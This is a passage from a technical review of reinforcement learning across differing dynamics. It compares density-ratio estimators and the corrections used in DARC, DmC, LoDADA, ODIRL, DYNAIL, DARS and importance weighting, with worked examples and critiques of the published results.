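Simulated robots can easily exceed it, because simulators often have so little randomness that even a small change in the physics can separate the two worlds' next states almost completely. If a coordinate of the next state varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its average differs by 0.5 between the worlds, the divergence is 50 nats. Blurring both distributions with noise of standard deviation 1 reduces this to about 0.12. DARC's input noise may therefore help by creating overlap as well as by preventing overfitting. But the classifiers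 then estimate the ratio between the blurred distributions, where small differences in dynamics may disappear.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, distinguish thin overlap, where the ratio exists but is hard to estimate, from missing support, where it does not exist. They class the density chasm as thin overlap. They also point out that errors in the log ratio add up along a trajectory. An error of 0.05 per step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps. The accumulated error is harmless if the error is the same for every action and the runs have a fixed length, but it can change the policy if the error favours some actions over others.

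If there are only a few reference-world transitions, a flexible network can memorise them and separate them perfectly from the practice data, even if the two worlds have identical dynamics. The cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the logits grow, so the size of the correction depends on when training stops.

### Remedies for thin overlap

Rhodes and colleagues split one easy classification problem into several harder ones. They create intermediate data sets by gradually mixing samples from one distribution with samples from the other, and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. Multiplying the estimated ratios gives the ratio between the endpoints:

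p₀ / p_m = (p₀ / p₁) × (p₁ / p₂) × … × (p_{m−1} / p_m)

Neighbouring data sets overlap, so each classifier makes informative mistakes. On the two bell curves, this method came very close to the truth with the same 10,000 samples. However, each classifier trains only on its own pair of data sets but must estimate a ratio at points that may be unlike anything in them. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) considers it a drawback and proposes estimating the average log-ratio directly. This average could help to monitor how much a policy exploits the difference between two worlds, but it could not replace the correction, which needs a value for every transition.

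The intermediate steps can also form a continuous path. A model learns how the log-density at a point changes along the path, and adding up those changes gives the log-ratio. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests this on two bell-shaped distributions whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart in every dimension. Their divergence is 8 nats per dimension, so it exceeds 20 nats in three dimensions. Its method was consistently more accurate than an earlier path method after the same number of training steps, and each step took about a third of the time.

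Another option is to estimate a ratio that has an upper limit. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) replaces the ratio g with 2g / (g + 1), which never exceeds 2. The paper cites simulations in which ordinary classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the samples were unequal in size or overlapped poorly, and reports that its own estimator is generally robust to both. Used as a reward correction, the logarithm of this relative ratio would limit the bonus for a transition typical of the reference world to 0.69, but the penalty for a transition that is very rare there could still be enormous.

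All of these methods need samples from both distributions, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes for the recent chained, path-based and feature-based estimators. These estimators can make better use of existing reference-world data, but they can't replace missing data.

### Measuring distances to neighbours

Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DmC*, use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without letting it act. They have up to a million transitions from the practice world but only 5,000 from the reference world. When they trained DARA's classifiers on data from the simulated ant, the outputs were nearly the same for every practice-world transition, and the reward corrections were close to zero. They attribute this to overfitting and to the imbalance between the data sets.

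They replace the classifiers with distances to nearest neighbours, which need no training. Each transition (s, a, s') becomes a single point with d coordinates. If the k-th nearest of N data points lies at distance ν, the density is roughly:

p ≈ k / (N × c × ν^d)

Here c is a constant that depends only on d. Comparing the densities of the two data sets at a practice-world transition gives its score:

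ρ = log(distance to the k-th nearest reference transition) − log(distance to the k-th nearest practice transition)

If those distances are 0.4 and 0.1, the score ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. A higher score means the transition looks less like one from the reference world. DmC turns the score into a weight, 1 / (1 + ρ − ρ_min), where ρ_min is the lowest score in the practice data. If ρ_min is 0, this transition has a weight of about 0.42.

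The score compares whole transitions, so it has the same flaw as a transition classifier used alone. It is lower for a transition with an unusual action, even if the action has the same effect in both environments. A score for the dynamics alone would need a second term, computed from the distances between state-action pairs. The flaw may matter little in offline learning, since a policy should already be cautious about actions that are rare in the reference data.

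DmC discards the half of the practice data with the lowest weights and weights the rest when learning from it. It also trains a diffusion model to generate more transitions with high weights, and keeps the policy close to the actions in the reference data. In 36 tasks where the reference world had half the normal gravity, its average score was about 45, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. DARA averaged 24. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an ordinary offline method that simply pools the data, averaged 23, so DARA's correction had hardly any effect.

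Le Pham Van and colleagues also tested the estimator itself by replacing the distances in DmC with a classifier-based score. The table gives the results on the ant, averaged over five random seeds, for reference data of three qualities.

| Version of DmC | Medium | Mixed medium and expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour score | 56.9 | 47.5 | 36.1 |
| Classifier score | 31.5 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
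| Nearest-neighbour score, generation not guided by it | 46.8 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, no generated data | 23.6 | 14.4 | 19.7 |

The choice of estimator and the generated data both made a large difference here. Without the generated data, the nearest-neighbour version did no better than the full method with a classifier score. On a simulated two-legged walker, the two estimators scored within 2 points of each other with both medium and expert data. The walker result for mixed data is unclear, because 59.2 appears as the classifier's score in the ablation but as the nearest-neighbour score in the main results.

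### Classifiers for local regions

Xia and colleagues keep the classifiers but train a separate one for each region of the state space. Their method, LoDADA, groups the reference-world transitions into clusters with similar next states, usually 30 or 50 of them. It then assigns each practice-world transition to the nearest cluster and discards those that are too far from any. The classifier in each cluster sees only the state and action, and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the reference world. If A is the share of reference-world samples in the cluster, the estimated ratio is:

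w(s, a) = [ (1 − A) / A ] × [ D / (1 − D) ]

LoDADA estimates each cluster's KL divergence by averaging −log w over the cluster's practice-world samples. It keeps 90% of the practice-world samples in the third of clusters with the lowest divergence, 80% in the middle third and 70% in the rest. It then gives more weight to the remaining transitions whose individual estimates are low.

These classifiers compare the state-action pairs that lead to a given next state in each world, instead of the next states that follow a given action. Xia and colleagues argue that the two divergences differ only by a constant. By Bayes' rule, this is true if each state-action pair is equally common in both data sets, but not in general. In the table of pushes and drags, the cluster of successes contains 720 pushes and 140 drags from the demonstrator, and 100 pushes and 560 drags from the learner. The local estimate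 of log w for a drag is −1.65, but the correct value is 0 because drags work identically on both floors. For a push, the estimate is 1.71 instead of 0.588. Clustering by next state makes the comparison more local but does not remove the effect of how often each action appears in each world's data.

LoDADA still did well in practice. Xia and colleagues tested it on 32 tasks in which gravity or friction ranged from a tenth to five times its normal value, again with 5,000 reference-world transitions. Its average score was 37.7, compared with 32.7 for DmC, 28.0 for IQL and 27.7 for DARA. It also had the highest total score when the robots' limbs changed size, when the disturbance varied between regions of the state space, and on maze and robotic-hand tasks. DmC's lead over OTDF, a method that matches transitions by optimal transport, was 41% in the DmC paper's gravity tests but only 4% here.

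The ablations suggest that the local classifiers play a modest role in LoDADA's performance. Across eight tasks with the half cheetah and the ant, the full method averaged 39.6. Replacing the classifier-based filter with a simple distance reduced this to 37.3. IQL reached 36.4 when Xia and colleagues gave it the same penalty for deviating from the actions in the reference data, with no estimate of the dynamics. LoDADA's advantage over plain IQL came entirely from the ant tasks. On the four half cheetah tasks, which changed the friction, plain IQL averaged 45.9 and LoDADA 45.3.

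Each local classifier also has less data. The clusters that Xia and colleagues examined each had 59 to 251 transitions from the reference world and 1,431 to 82,304 from the practice world. They take the classifiers' early convergence and small training losses as signs of stability, but the loss is also small when two samples are easy to separate, which is when the size of the ratio is hardest to determine. When they removed up to half of the reference data, performance stayed fairly stable in most cases. It fell more noticeably when only 10 to 20% was left, an average of 17 to 33 transitions per cluster with 30 clusters.

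## How is the correction built into imitation and reward learning?

DARC adds the correction to a reward that an engineer has already written. In imitation learning, a discriminator has to supply the reward, so the correction can be added in two places. ODIRL (off-dynamics inverse reinforcement learning), by Kang and colleagues, puts it inside the discriminator. DYNAIL (dynamics adapted imitation learning), by Liu and colleagues, adds it to the reward the discriminator produces. Both methods build on AIRL.

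### AIRL's discriminator

A GAIL discriminator is a poor place to look for a reward after training. Once the learner behaves like the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. AIRL, which they introduced, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [ exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) ]

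The learner's policy is already known, so AIRL uses π(a | s) directly and trains only f. Suppose the learner and the demonstrator visit the same states equally often. The best possible D is then the demonstrator's probability of the action divided by the sum of the two policies' probabilities, so f must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. If the demonstrator pushes the box 80% of the time and the learner 20%, f(push) is log 0.8 and D(push) is 0.8. Once the learner also pushes 80% of the time, D(push) falls to 0.5, but f(push) remains log 0.8.

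The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Maximising the average of this reward is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward. An earlier design applied the same formula to whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found that its estimates varied too much for the learner to make progress.

They also noticed that f, in this form, mostly encourages mimicry of the demonstrator's actions. Their final version looks at the next state too and splits f into parts:

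f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + γ × h(s') − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The terms in h are a *shaping* reward, which rewards the learner for moving to states with a high h and penalizes it for leaving them. Shaping does not change which policy is best, so we cannot tell from demonstrations how much of it a reward contains. h is meant to absorb the shaping so that less of it ends up in g. When the reward has to carry over to new dynamics, g takes only the state as input.

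### ODIRL: the correction inside the discriminator

AIRL's f comes from a maximum-likelihood problem: find the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, given the dynamics. With two worlds, there are two sets of dynamics to keep apart. The demonstrations follow the demonstrator's, and the policy that trains on f will follow the learner's. Writing r for the reward that explains the demonstrations in their own world, the two trajectory densities are:

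demonstrations ∝ p(s₁) × [product of p_demonstrator(s' | s, a)] × exp(total r)

model ∝ p(s₁) × [product of p_learner(s' | s, a)] × exp(total f)

They are equal if, on every transition,

f = r + log p_demonstrator(s' | s, a) − log p_learner(s' | s, a)

ODIRL therefore needs a reward equal to r plus the log-ratio correction. The same result follows from the KL divergence of the model from the demonstrations, which is the average of Σ [ r + log p_demonstrator − f − log p_learner ] plus a difference of normalising constants. The average must run over the demonstrator's behaviour in its own world, because a KL divergence averages under its first distribution. Kang and colleagues' printed equation takes one of its two expectations under a different distribution, which looks like a slip. It does not affect the formula for f, because that formula follows from matching the densities transition by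 transition.

ODIRL estimates the correction with DARC's pair of classifiers. The estimate enters the discriminator's exponent only when the input is a demonstrated transition. For the densities to match, the exponent there has to be f minus the correction, which is r. The learner's own transitions go through the ordinary AIRL discriminator, and the policy trains on f without any further correction. (Kang and colleagues print the policy's reward with its sign reversed. Fu and colleagues' paper has the same reversal where it describes the earlier whole-trajectory method, but the correct sign in its own algorithm.)

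Suppose the demonstrator pushes the box 80% of the time and drags it with the rope the other 20%. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would do this if r were log 0.8 for a push and log 0.2 for a drag.

| Event | r | Correction | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, success | −0.223 | +0.588 | 0.365 |
| Push, slip | −0.223 | −1.609 | −1.833 |
| Push, average on the learner's floor | −0.223 | −0.511 | −0.734 |
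| Drag, either outcome | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |

A learner that trains on f pushes 71% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 80%, even though it would do better to drag every time. The correction subtracts an amount that depends on how different pushing is on the two floors, and it doesn't account for how well dragging works.

The later journal version, *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the method as giving higher rewards to demonstrations that do not exploit the discrepancies between the worlds. The formula has this effect on the learner's trajectories, where the correction averages −0.511 per push. It has the opposite effect on the demonstrator's trajectories, where pushes succeed 90% of the time and the correction therefore averages +0.37 per push. Demonstrations that rely on the difference in dynamics thus score higher under f than under r. This does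 no direct harm, since the policy collects f only in the learner's world, but it makes f a poor measure of which demonstrations suit the learner.

Kang and colleagues tested ODIRL on the maze where AIRL had failed and on the half cheetah and ant with disabled joints. They report that the method was effective and scaled to the high-dimensional robots. They also varied the method's scaling factor, α, but three random seeds give weak evidence for how to set it. The method also requires that the learner can still interact with the demonstrator's environment.

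### DYNAIL: the correction added to the discriminator's reward

DYNAIL needs only recorded demonstrations. Its objective is the reverse KL divergence from the DARC derivation, with the demonstrator's world as the reference world:

minimise KL( learner's trajectories ‖ demonstrator's trajectories )

Expanding the divergence in the same way as for DARC gives a policy that maximises the average, in the learner's world, of

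Σ [ r(s, a) − η × log π(a | s) + η × correction ]

where η is a temperature. A discriminator stands in for r and the entropy term, as in AIRL. It looks only at the state and action, and its loss is:

loss of D = − [average of log D(s, a) over demonstrations] − [average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the learner's data]

The transition classifier and the state-action classifier have the same loss, with their own outputs in place of D. The policy then receives this reward:

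reward = log D − log(1 − D) + η × (transition logit − state-action logit)

In each round of training, the learner acts in its own environment, all three networks are updated on the demonstrations and the new data, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the resulting reward to improve the policy. Liu and colleagues clip the discriminator's logit to between −20 and 20 and the correction to between −5 and 5. They note that clipping matters in practice because simulators with deterministic dynamics can break the assumptions behind the KL divergence.

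### At η = 1, one discriminator does the work of three networks

The discriminator and the state-action classifier have the same inputs, data and loss. They must therefore have the same optimum, a logit of log [ρ_demonstrator(s, a) / ρ_learner(s, a)], where ρ is how often each state-action pair occurs. Liu and colleagues do not draw the consequence, but it follows in one line. With both networks at their optimum, DYNAIL's reward is:

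reward = (1 − η) × state-action logit + η × transition logit

At η = 1 the state-action logit cancels, leaving the logit of a single classifier trained to distinguish demonstrated transitions (s, a, s') from the learner's. DYNAIL is then adversarial imitation with the next state added to the discriminator's input. In practice the cancellation is inexact, because the networks start from different random weights and the clipping limits differ, but these differences hardly justify training two extra networks. For any other η, two networks would be enough.

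Using the transition logit alone was an error in DARC because it rewarded the learner for copying the action frequencies in the reference data. An imitation learner is supposed to copy those frequencies, so DYNAIL has to add the state-action logit that DARC has to subtract, and uses it as the imitation reward.

AIRL's final version cannot represent the correction, even though its f also depends on s', because f is split into g and h. In the formula for f, the gap between a success and a slip is γ × [h(success) − h(slip)], whatever the action. The correction requires a gap of 0.588 + 1.609 = 2.197 for pushes and zero for drags, and no choice of g and h can produce both.

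Random outcomes cause other problems for this form of f. Fu and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reward when the world is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. When outcomes are random, f is only a single noisy sample of how good an action is. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, also report that adversarial methods that rely on reward shaping perform worse in stochastic environments. To address this, they estimate a transition model and build it into the shaping term.

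A discriminator with unrestricted access to transitions can stop being useful if the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's transitions. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, consider a discriminator that compares pairs of successive states. In this situation it can become perfectly accurate at separating the learner's data from the demonstrator's, and its output then does not indicate which behaviour is closer to the demonstrator's. Adding the action to the input does not make the two data sets harder to separate, so the same problem applies to the single discriminator at η = 1 and to DYNAIL's transition classifier at any other η.

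### What η controls

With perfect classifiers, DYNAIL finds the policy that minimises the following sum:

KL( ρ_learner ‖ ρ_demonstrator ) + η × average of KL( p_learner ‖ p_demonstrator )

The first term measures how far the learner's choices are from the demonstrator's, and the second measures how much those choices rely on actions that work differently in the two worlds. For a single choice between pushing and dragging, the solution multiplies the demonstrator's 80% share of pushes by exp(−0.511 × η) and then renormalises. The table shows the result for several values of η. Its last two columns give the learner's success rate if dragging works 70% of the time, as before, and if it works only 20% of the time. In both cases the demonstrations are the same and dragging is still identical on both floors.

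| η | Share of pushes | Success rate, drags work 70% | Success rate, drags work 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| 1 | 71% | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 34% | 63% | 30% |
| 8 | 6% | 69% | 22% |

The row for η = 1 matches the policy trained on ODIRL's f, so the two methods have the same solution here, although they insert the correction in different places. A larger η helps when the alternative to pushing is good and hurts when that alternative is bad. The learner cannot determine which case applies from the demonstrations and the two sets of dynamics, because neither shows how much the demonstrator values the success rates.

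Liu and colleagues choose η without access to the reward. For each candidate value, they train a policy, then train a new classifier to separate the policy's transitions from the demonstrated ones. The classifier's average logit estimates KL( learner's transitions ‖ demonstrated transitions ), and they keep the η with the smallest estimate. On an ant with one crippled leg, they tried values from 0.5 to 1,024 and found that a smaller divergence went with a higher return.

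But this divergence is the sum above with η set to 1. A policy that minimises the sum at η = 1 therefore has the smallest possible divergence, so with perfect classifiers and perfect optimisation the rule would always select η = 1. It would do so in both versions of the box example, even though a larger η is better for a learner with a good alternative and η = 0 is better for a learner with a bad one. If the rule selects another value in practice, it is compensating for something the theory leaves out, likely clipping. For example, clipping a correction of −50 to −5 removes nine tenths of the penalty, and setting η to 10 would restore it. The sweep does provide evidence that matching transitions was a good proxy for the return on that ant.

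### What DYNAIL's theorem bounds

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy strays from the demonstrations:

KL( learned policy in the demonstrator's world ‖ demonstrations ) ≤ KL( best policy in the demonstrator's world ‖ demonstrations ) + O( γ / (1 − γ) × √ε )

The "best policy" is the one with the highest return in the *learner's* world, and ε is the average KL divergence between the two worlds' dynamics along that policy's path in that world. Both KL terms compare distributions over state-action pairs. The proof resembles DARC's but avoids its gap by defining ε directly as a divergence. It relies on the clipped logits to keep the constants finite. But it also needs a value of η that keeps the best policy within the permitted limit, and nobody knows the best policy in advance.

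The bound concerns what would happen if the learned policy ran in the demonstrator's world, where a DYNAIL policy normally never runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say that the analysis would extend to the learner's world if a reward signal were available.

Under this restriction, the theorem guarantees little, as the box example shows. The best policy for the slippery floor always drags. On the demonstrator's floor, that policy has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61, from demonstrations that contain 20% drags, so the theorem guarantees only a policy with a divergence of at most 1.61. Copying the demonstrator exactly, with no correction, meets this bound with a divergence of zero, but the resulting policy pushes 80% of the time on the slippery floor, where half its pushes fail.

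The additive error is also large. Liu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, so γ / (1 − γ) is 99. By Pinsker's inequality, the total difference between a policy's state distributions in the two worlds is then at most 99 × √(2ε). This difference can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0002 per step, and a single push contributes 0.51.

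### DYNAIL on damaged robots

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Liu and colleagues recorded 40 trajectories from a demonstrator in each original environment and ran every method 20 times, compared with three runs in the DARC and ODIRL papers. They compared their method with behavioural cloning, AIRL, two variants of AIRL (one with a state-only reward), GAIfO (which matches pairs of successive states) and GWIL (which aligns whole trajectories).

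The main series of experiments used an ant with eight joints to control. When the learner had the demonstrator's body, all the methods learned well. With one crippled leg, DYNAIL did better than the others, and with two its lead widened. A working correction should produce this pattern, since the correction vanishes when the bodies match and matters more as they diverge.

DYNAIL also had the best results on five further tasks:

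- a half cheetah with one joint that ignores its commands
- a half cheetah with an obstacle behind it
- a seven-jointed reaching arm with one joint that ignores its commands
- a four-legged robot on a floor with very low friction
- a humanoid with a broken abdominal joint

When one of the learner's joints is dead, the correction probably helps by focusing imitation on the parts of the demonstration that the learner can reproduce. As in DARC, the learner avoids the penalty by sending that joint commands near zero. The discriminator then compares its behaviour with the moments when the demonstrator also left the joint alone. Without the correction, the learner can collect imitation reward for sending the demonstrator's command to a joint that does nothing.

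On the half cheetah with the obstacle, DYNAIL earned more reward than an agent trained on the true reward in the learner's world. That agent learned the easier backwards gait and hit the obstacle, as in DARC's version of this task, while DYNAIL had demonstrations of a robot running forwards. DYNAIL's advantage came mostly from those demonstrations. The result also shows that the agents Liu and colleagues use to mark optimal performance are not always optimal.

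The comparison doesn't include an ordinary adversarial learner with an unrestricted discriminator on (s, a, s'), which is what DYNAIL reduces to at η = 1. AIRL's discriminator, as Liu and colleagues describe it, takes only the state and action, and GAIfO's takes only the states. The results therefore show that information about the dynamics helps, but not whether separate classifiers and a tunable η improve on a discriminator that takes the whole transition as input.

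### Correcting a reward for learned skills

A reward can also be learned without a demonstrator. In unsupervised skill discovery, a policy receives a random code ω and tries to behave so distinctively that a classifier can guess the code from the states it reaches. One code may come to mean running forwards and another running backwards. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, add the log-ratio correction to this reward, in a method called DARS. The setting is transfer, so the policy trains in a simulator (the practice world) and then moves to the world of eventual use (the reference world):

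reward = log q(ω | s') + β × [ log p_reference(s' | s, a) − log p_practice(s' | s, a) ]

DARS trains q, the classifier that guesses the code, on data from a separate "probing" policy, which explores the simulator and turns the places it reaches into goals. A second policy learns to reach those goals under the corrected reward. Only this second policy visits the reference world, on every tenth iteration, and DARS uses the data it collects there to train the usual two classifiers.

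In the experiments β is 10, so the correction has ten times the weight it has in DARC. In one maze, the reference world had a wall that was missing from the practice world. A path through the missing wall's position earned a steadily rising skill reward, then a severe penalty when it crossed that position around the sixth step, and the trained policy went around it.

In goal-reaching tests, DARS did better than fine-tuning with the same amount of reference-world experience, and within a million steps it came close to a policy trained entirely in the reference world. It matched a version of DARC whose reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal on one pair of mazes, and did better on a pair that required more exploration. The learned skill reward reflected the layout of the walls, so seeking higher reward led the agent around them, whereas a distance reward leads it into dead ends.

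The DARS paper also includes a test on real hardware, which the ODIRL and DYNAIL papers lack. The policy trained on a simulated four-legged robot, but the real robot had a broken left hind leg. The table gives the hours of real-world interaction before a usable skill appeared, including time spent resetting the robot by hand.

| Method | Moving forwards and backwards | Keeping balance |
|---|---|---|
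| Training only on the real robot | more than 6 | more than 6 |
| Training in simulation, then fine-tuning | more than 6 | 4 |
| DARS | 3 | 1 |

This experiment covers one robot with one kind of damage, and the damage is again in the reference world, where DARC's correction works best. Still, three hours of robot time is practical.

### Other ways to imitate across worlds

Guo and colleagues' method, DARAIL, uses imitation to fix a weakness in the correction. DARC makes the policy's trajectories in the practice world look like good trajectories from the reference world, but when the policy moves to the reference world, its actions have different effects and the trajectories change. DARAIL therefore treats the trajectories that DARC produces in the practice world as demonstrations and trains another policy to reproduce their states. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on four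 simulated robots. ODIRL and DYNAIL don't need this second stage in their imitation setting, because the policy stays in the world where it trained.

*Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the transition instead of the reward. The policy acts in the practice world, and a diffusion model translates each resulting next state into one that the reference world might have produced. A reward model scores the translated transition, and a behavioural cloning term keeps the policy near demonstrations from the reference world. A log-ratio correction can only indicate that a transition is untypical of the reference world, while translation also supplies a typical one to replace it. However, this requires a generative model of next states, which DARC's classifiers were meant to avoid.

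Some imitation methods use classifier-based ratios that don't compare dynamics. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a discriminator on data from the learner's world to separate a set of expert state-action pairs from the full pool. It then blends the resulting ratio with one from a source world, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. Unlike ODIRL and DYNAIL, it requires some expert data from the learner's world. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* instead limits imitation to states that are reachable under every version of the dynamics.

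When we can choose the demonstrator's world, the difference in dynamics can even be useful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations collected under several dynamics, because a reward that explains behaviour in all of them is more likely to transfer. The method first cycles through the available worlds, then collects demonstrations from whichever would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

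Preference learning, which infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, faces the same problem when the choices come from one task and the learner must perform another. *PrefO2O* (2026) maps trajectories from both tasks into a shared space and matches them by optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points with the least total mismatch. It then uses these matches to generate artificial preferences for the new task without collecting more from people. The shared space allows the two tasks to have different states and actions, which a log-ratio correction would not.

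## What changes if samples are reweighted instead?

The ratio between two worlds' transition probabilities can also correct the data and leave the reward alone. *Importance weighting* multiplies each sample's contribution by its likelihood under the distribution of interest, P, divided by its likelihood under the distribution that produced it, Q:

average of f(x) under P = average of [ P(x) / Q(x) ] × f(x) under Q

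In the box example, the demonstrator's 800 recorded pushes include 720 successes and 80 slips. On the learner's floor, half of all pushes slip. To match that floor, each success gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and each slip gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Successes and slips then count as 400 pushes each.

The sample weight has the learner's probability in the numerator, because the data come from the demonstrator's world and have to represent the learner's. The log-ratio correction has that probability in the denominator. In transfer, data from the practice world have to represent the reference world, so the weight is the exponential of the correction.

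### Reusing experience from other tasks

*Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) weights transitions recorded on older tasks to speed up learning on a new one. Its algorithm builds on fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. In each round, fitted Q-iteration labels every recorded transition with its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, then fits a regression model to the labels.

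If the dynamics differ between tasks, labels from an older task are wrong on average. Weighting each transition by p_new(s' | s, a) / p_old(s' | s, a) corrects the regression. Each label depends on a single transition, so the algorithm doesn't need to multiply the weights of successive steps.

Tirinzoni and colleagues weight rewards and transitions separately, because an older task might have the same dynamics as the new one but a completely different reward. A joint weight would then be close to zero for transitions that are good evidence about the dynamics. They therefore fit a model of the new task's reward first and use its predictions in the labels. They estimate the weights with Gaussian processes, which predict an average and its uncertainty, rather than with classifiers.

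They tested the method on three simulated problems, with 20 runs of each:

- In a navigation task with puddles, it learned an optimal policy within 20 episodes, which fitted Q-iteration alone could not do. When the puddles also slowed the agent down, so that the dynamics differed between tasks, a method that pooled all transitions without weights never reached the optimal policy.
- On a two-link pendulum, it kept almost all the reward samples from an older swing-up task and discarded those from a task with a different goal. It used many old transitions at first and dropped most of them once it had enough new data.
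- For a new water reservoir, it used 30 years of daily records from each of six other reservoirs. It immediately did better than the hand-written expert policy that had produced those records.

All of this requires rewards, which an imitator does not have. When rewards are available, weighting also solves the box problem. The weighted average reward is 0.5 for the demonstrator's pushes and 0.7 for its drags, so the learner should drag.

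### What reweighted demonstrations represent

A demonstration's probability is the product of the demonstrator's action probabilities and its world's transition probabilities. Multiplying by p_learner / p_demonstrator at every step cancels the demonstrator's dynamics:

[product of p_demonstrator(s' | s, a) × π_demonstrator(a | s)] × [product of p_learner / p_demonstrator] = product of p_learner(s' | s, a) × π_demonstrator(a | s)

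The reweighted data therefore show how the demonstrator's policy would perform in the learner's world, where it may do badly. On the slippery floor, the demonstrator's mix of 80% pushes and 20% drags succeeds 54% of the time, compared with 70% for dragging every time. A learner that clones the reweighted demonstrations still pushes 80% of the time, because the weights for any given state and action average exactly 1 and so don't change how common each action is in a state.

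Reweighting changes how much each state counts. Suppose some demonstrations show how to reposition the box after a slip. Slips follow only a tenth of the demonstrator's pushes but half of the learner's, so weighting gives the recovery five times as much influence. This could reduce the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. But the learner still copies choices that suited the demonstrator's floor, unless it uses the weights to infer the demonstrator's reward instead.

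### The cost in variance

A few large weights can dominate an average. The usual measure of this is the *second moment*, the average squared weight. For one demonstrated push, it is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5², or 2.78. For a run of independent pushes, the weights multiply, and so do their second moments. Dividing the number of runs by the second moment gives a rough estimate of how many unweighted runs would be equally informative.

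| Pushes per run | Second moment | Equivalent of 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 5 | 165 | 6 |
| 20 | 750 million | far less than 1 |

A typical run of 20 demonstrated pushes has 18 successes and 2 slips, which gives it a weight of about 0.0006. The true average weight is 1, but most of it comes from runs with around ten slips. Only about seven demonstrated runs in a million have ten or more slips, so a set of 1,000 demonstrations almost certainly contains none.

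The second moment of the weights depends on the direction of reweighting. Pushes recorded on the slippery floor and reweighted to represent the demonstrator's floor get weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Their second moment is 1.64 per push and about 20,000 over 20 pushes. This is still far too large, but it is much smaller than the 750 million in the opposite direction because both outcomes are common on the slippery floor.

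Tirinzoni and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term grows with the fourth root of the weights' second moment. For single pushes, weighting increases this term by about 29%. If the algorithm needed the product of the weights over 20 pushes, the term would be 165 times as large as without weighting. Halving the term takes about 40 times as many samples.

### Three ways to control the weights

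One option is to weight each step separately instead of multiplying the weights across steps. This is exact in fitted Q-iteration, where each regression concerns one transition. It isn't exact if the weight multiplies a step's reward, because the learner still reaches that step as often as it did in the original world. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if two pushes in a row succeed, and each push succeeds 90% of the time in the data but 50% of the time on the learner's floor. The demonstrator's average reward is 0.81, and the same policy would average 0.25 on the learner's floor. Weighting only the rewarded step gives 0.45, because the first push is still counted as succeeding 90% of the time.

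Another option is to clip the weights. For runs of five pushes, a limit of 100 reduces the second moment of the weights from 165 to 18. The limit affects only runs with four or five slips, and it lowers their share of the total weight from the correct 19% to 5%. Clipping therefore makes the learner's floor look less slippery than it is.

The log-ratio correction avoids the product by turning it into a sum. Over 20 demonstrated pushes, the weight has a standard deviation of about 27,000, while its logarithm has one of about 2.9. Eysenbach and colleagues show how the two are related. For transfer, they start from the identity behind the archery plot, applied to whole runs:

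average of exp(return), reference world = average of [product of weights] × exp(return), practice world

They then take the logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so moving the logarithm inside the practice-world average gives a lower bound, which is the average of the reward plus the correction.

This step can change which action looks best. Suppose the learner practises on the slippery floor and will later work on the demonstrator's floor, where pushing is the better choice. The exact expression, which weights the samples, gives 0.93 for a push and 0.79 for a drag. The lower bound, which uses the logarithm, gives −0.01 and 0.70, so dragging looks better. Weighting ranks the two actions correctly but needs a lot of data over long runs. The logarithm is stable, but it is biased against any action whose effects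 differ between the two worlds.

In DARC's experiments, stability mattered more. One of the eight baselines ran ordinary reinforcement learning on practice-world samples, weighting each by the exponential of the correction. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it performed poorly and say such weights are often numerically unstable. However, in three of their four tasks, only the reference robot had a dead joint, which is the case that suits DARC best.

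### Why DARC's policies do worse after deployment

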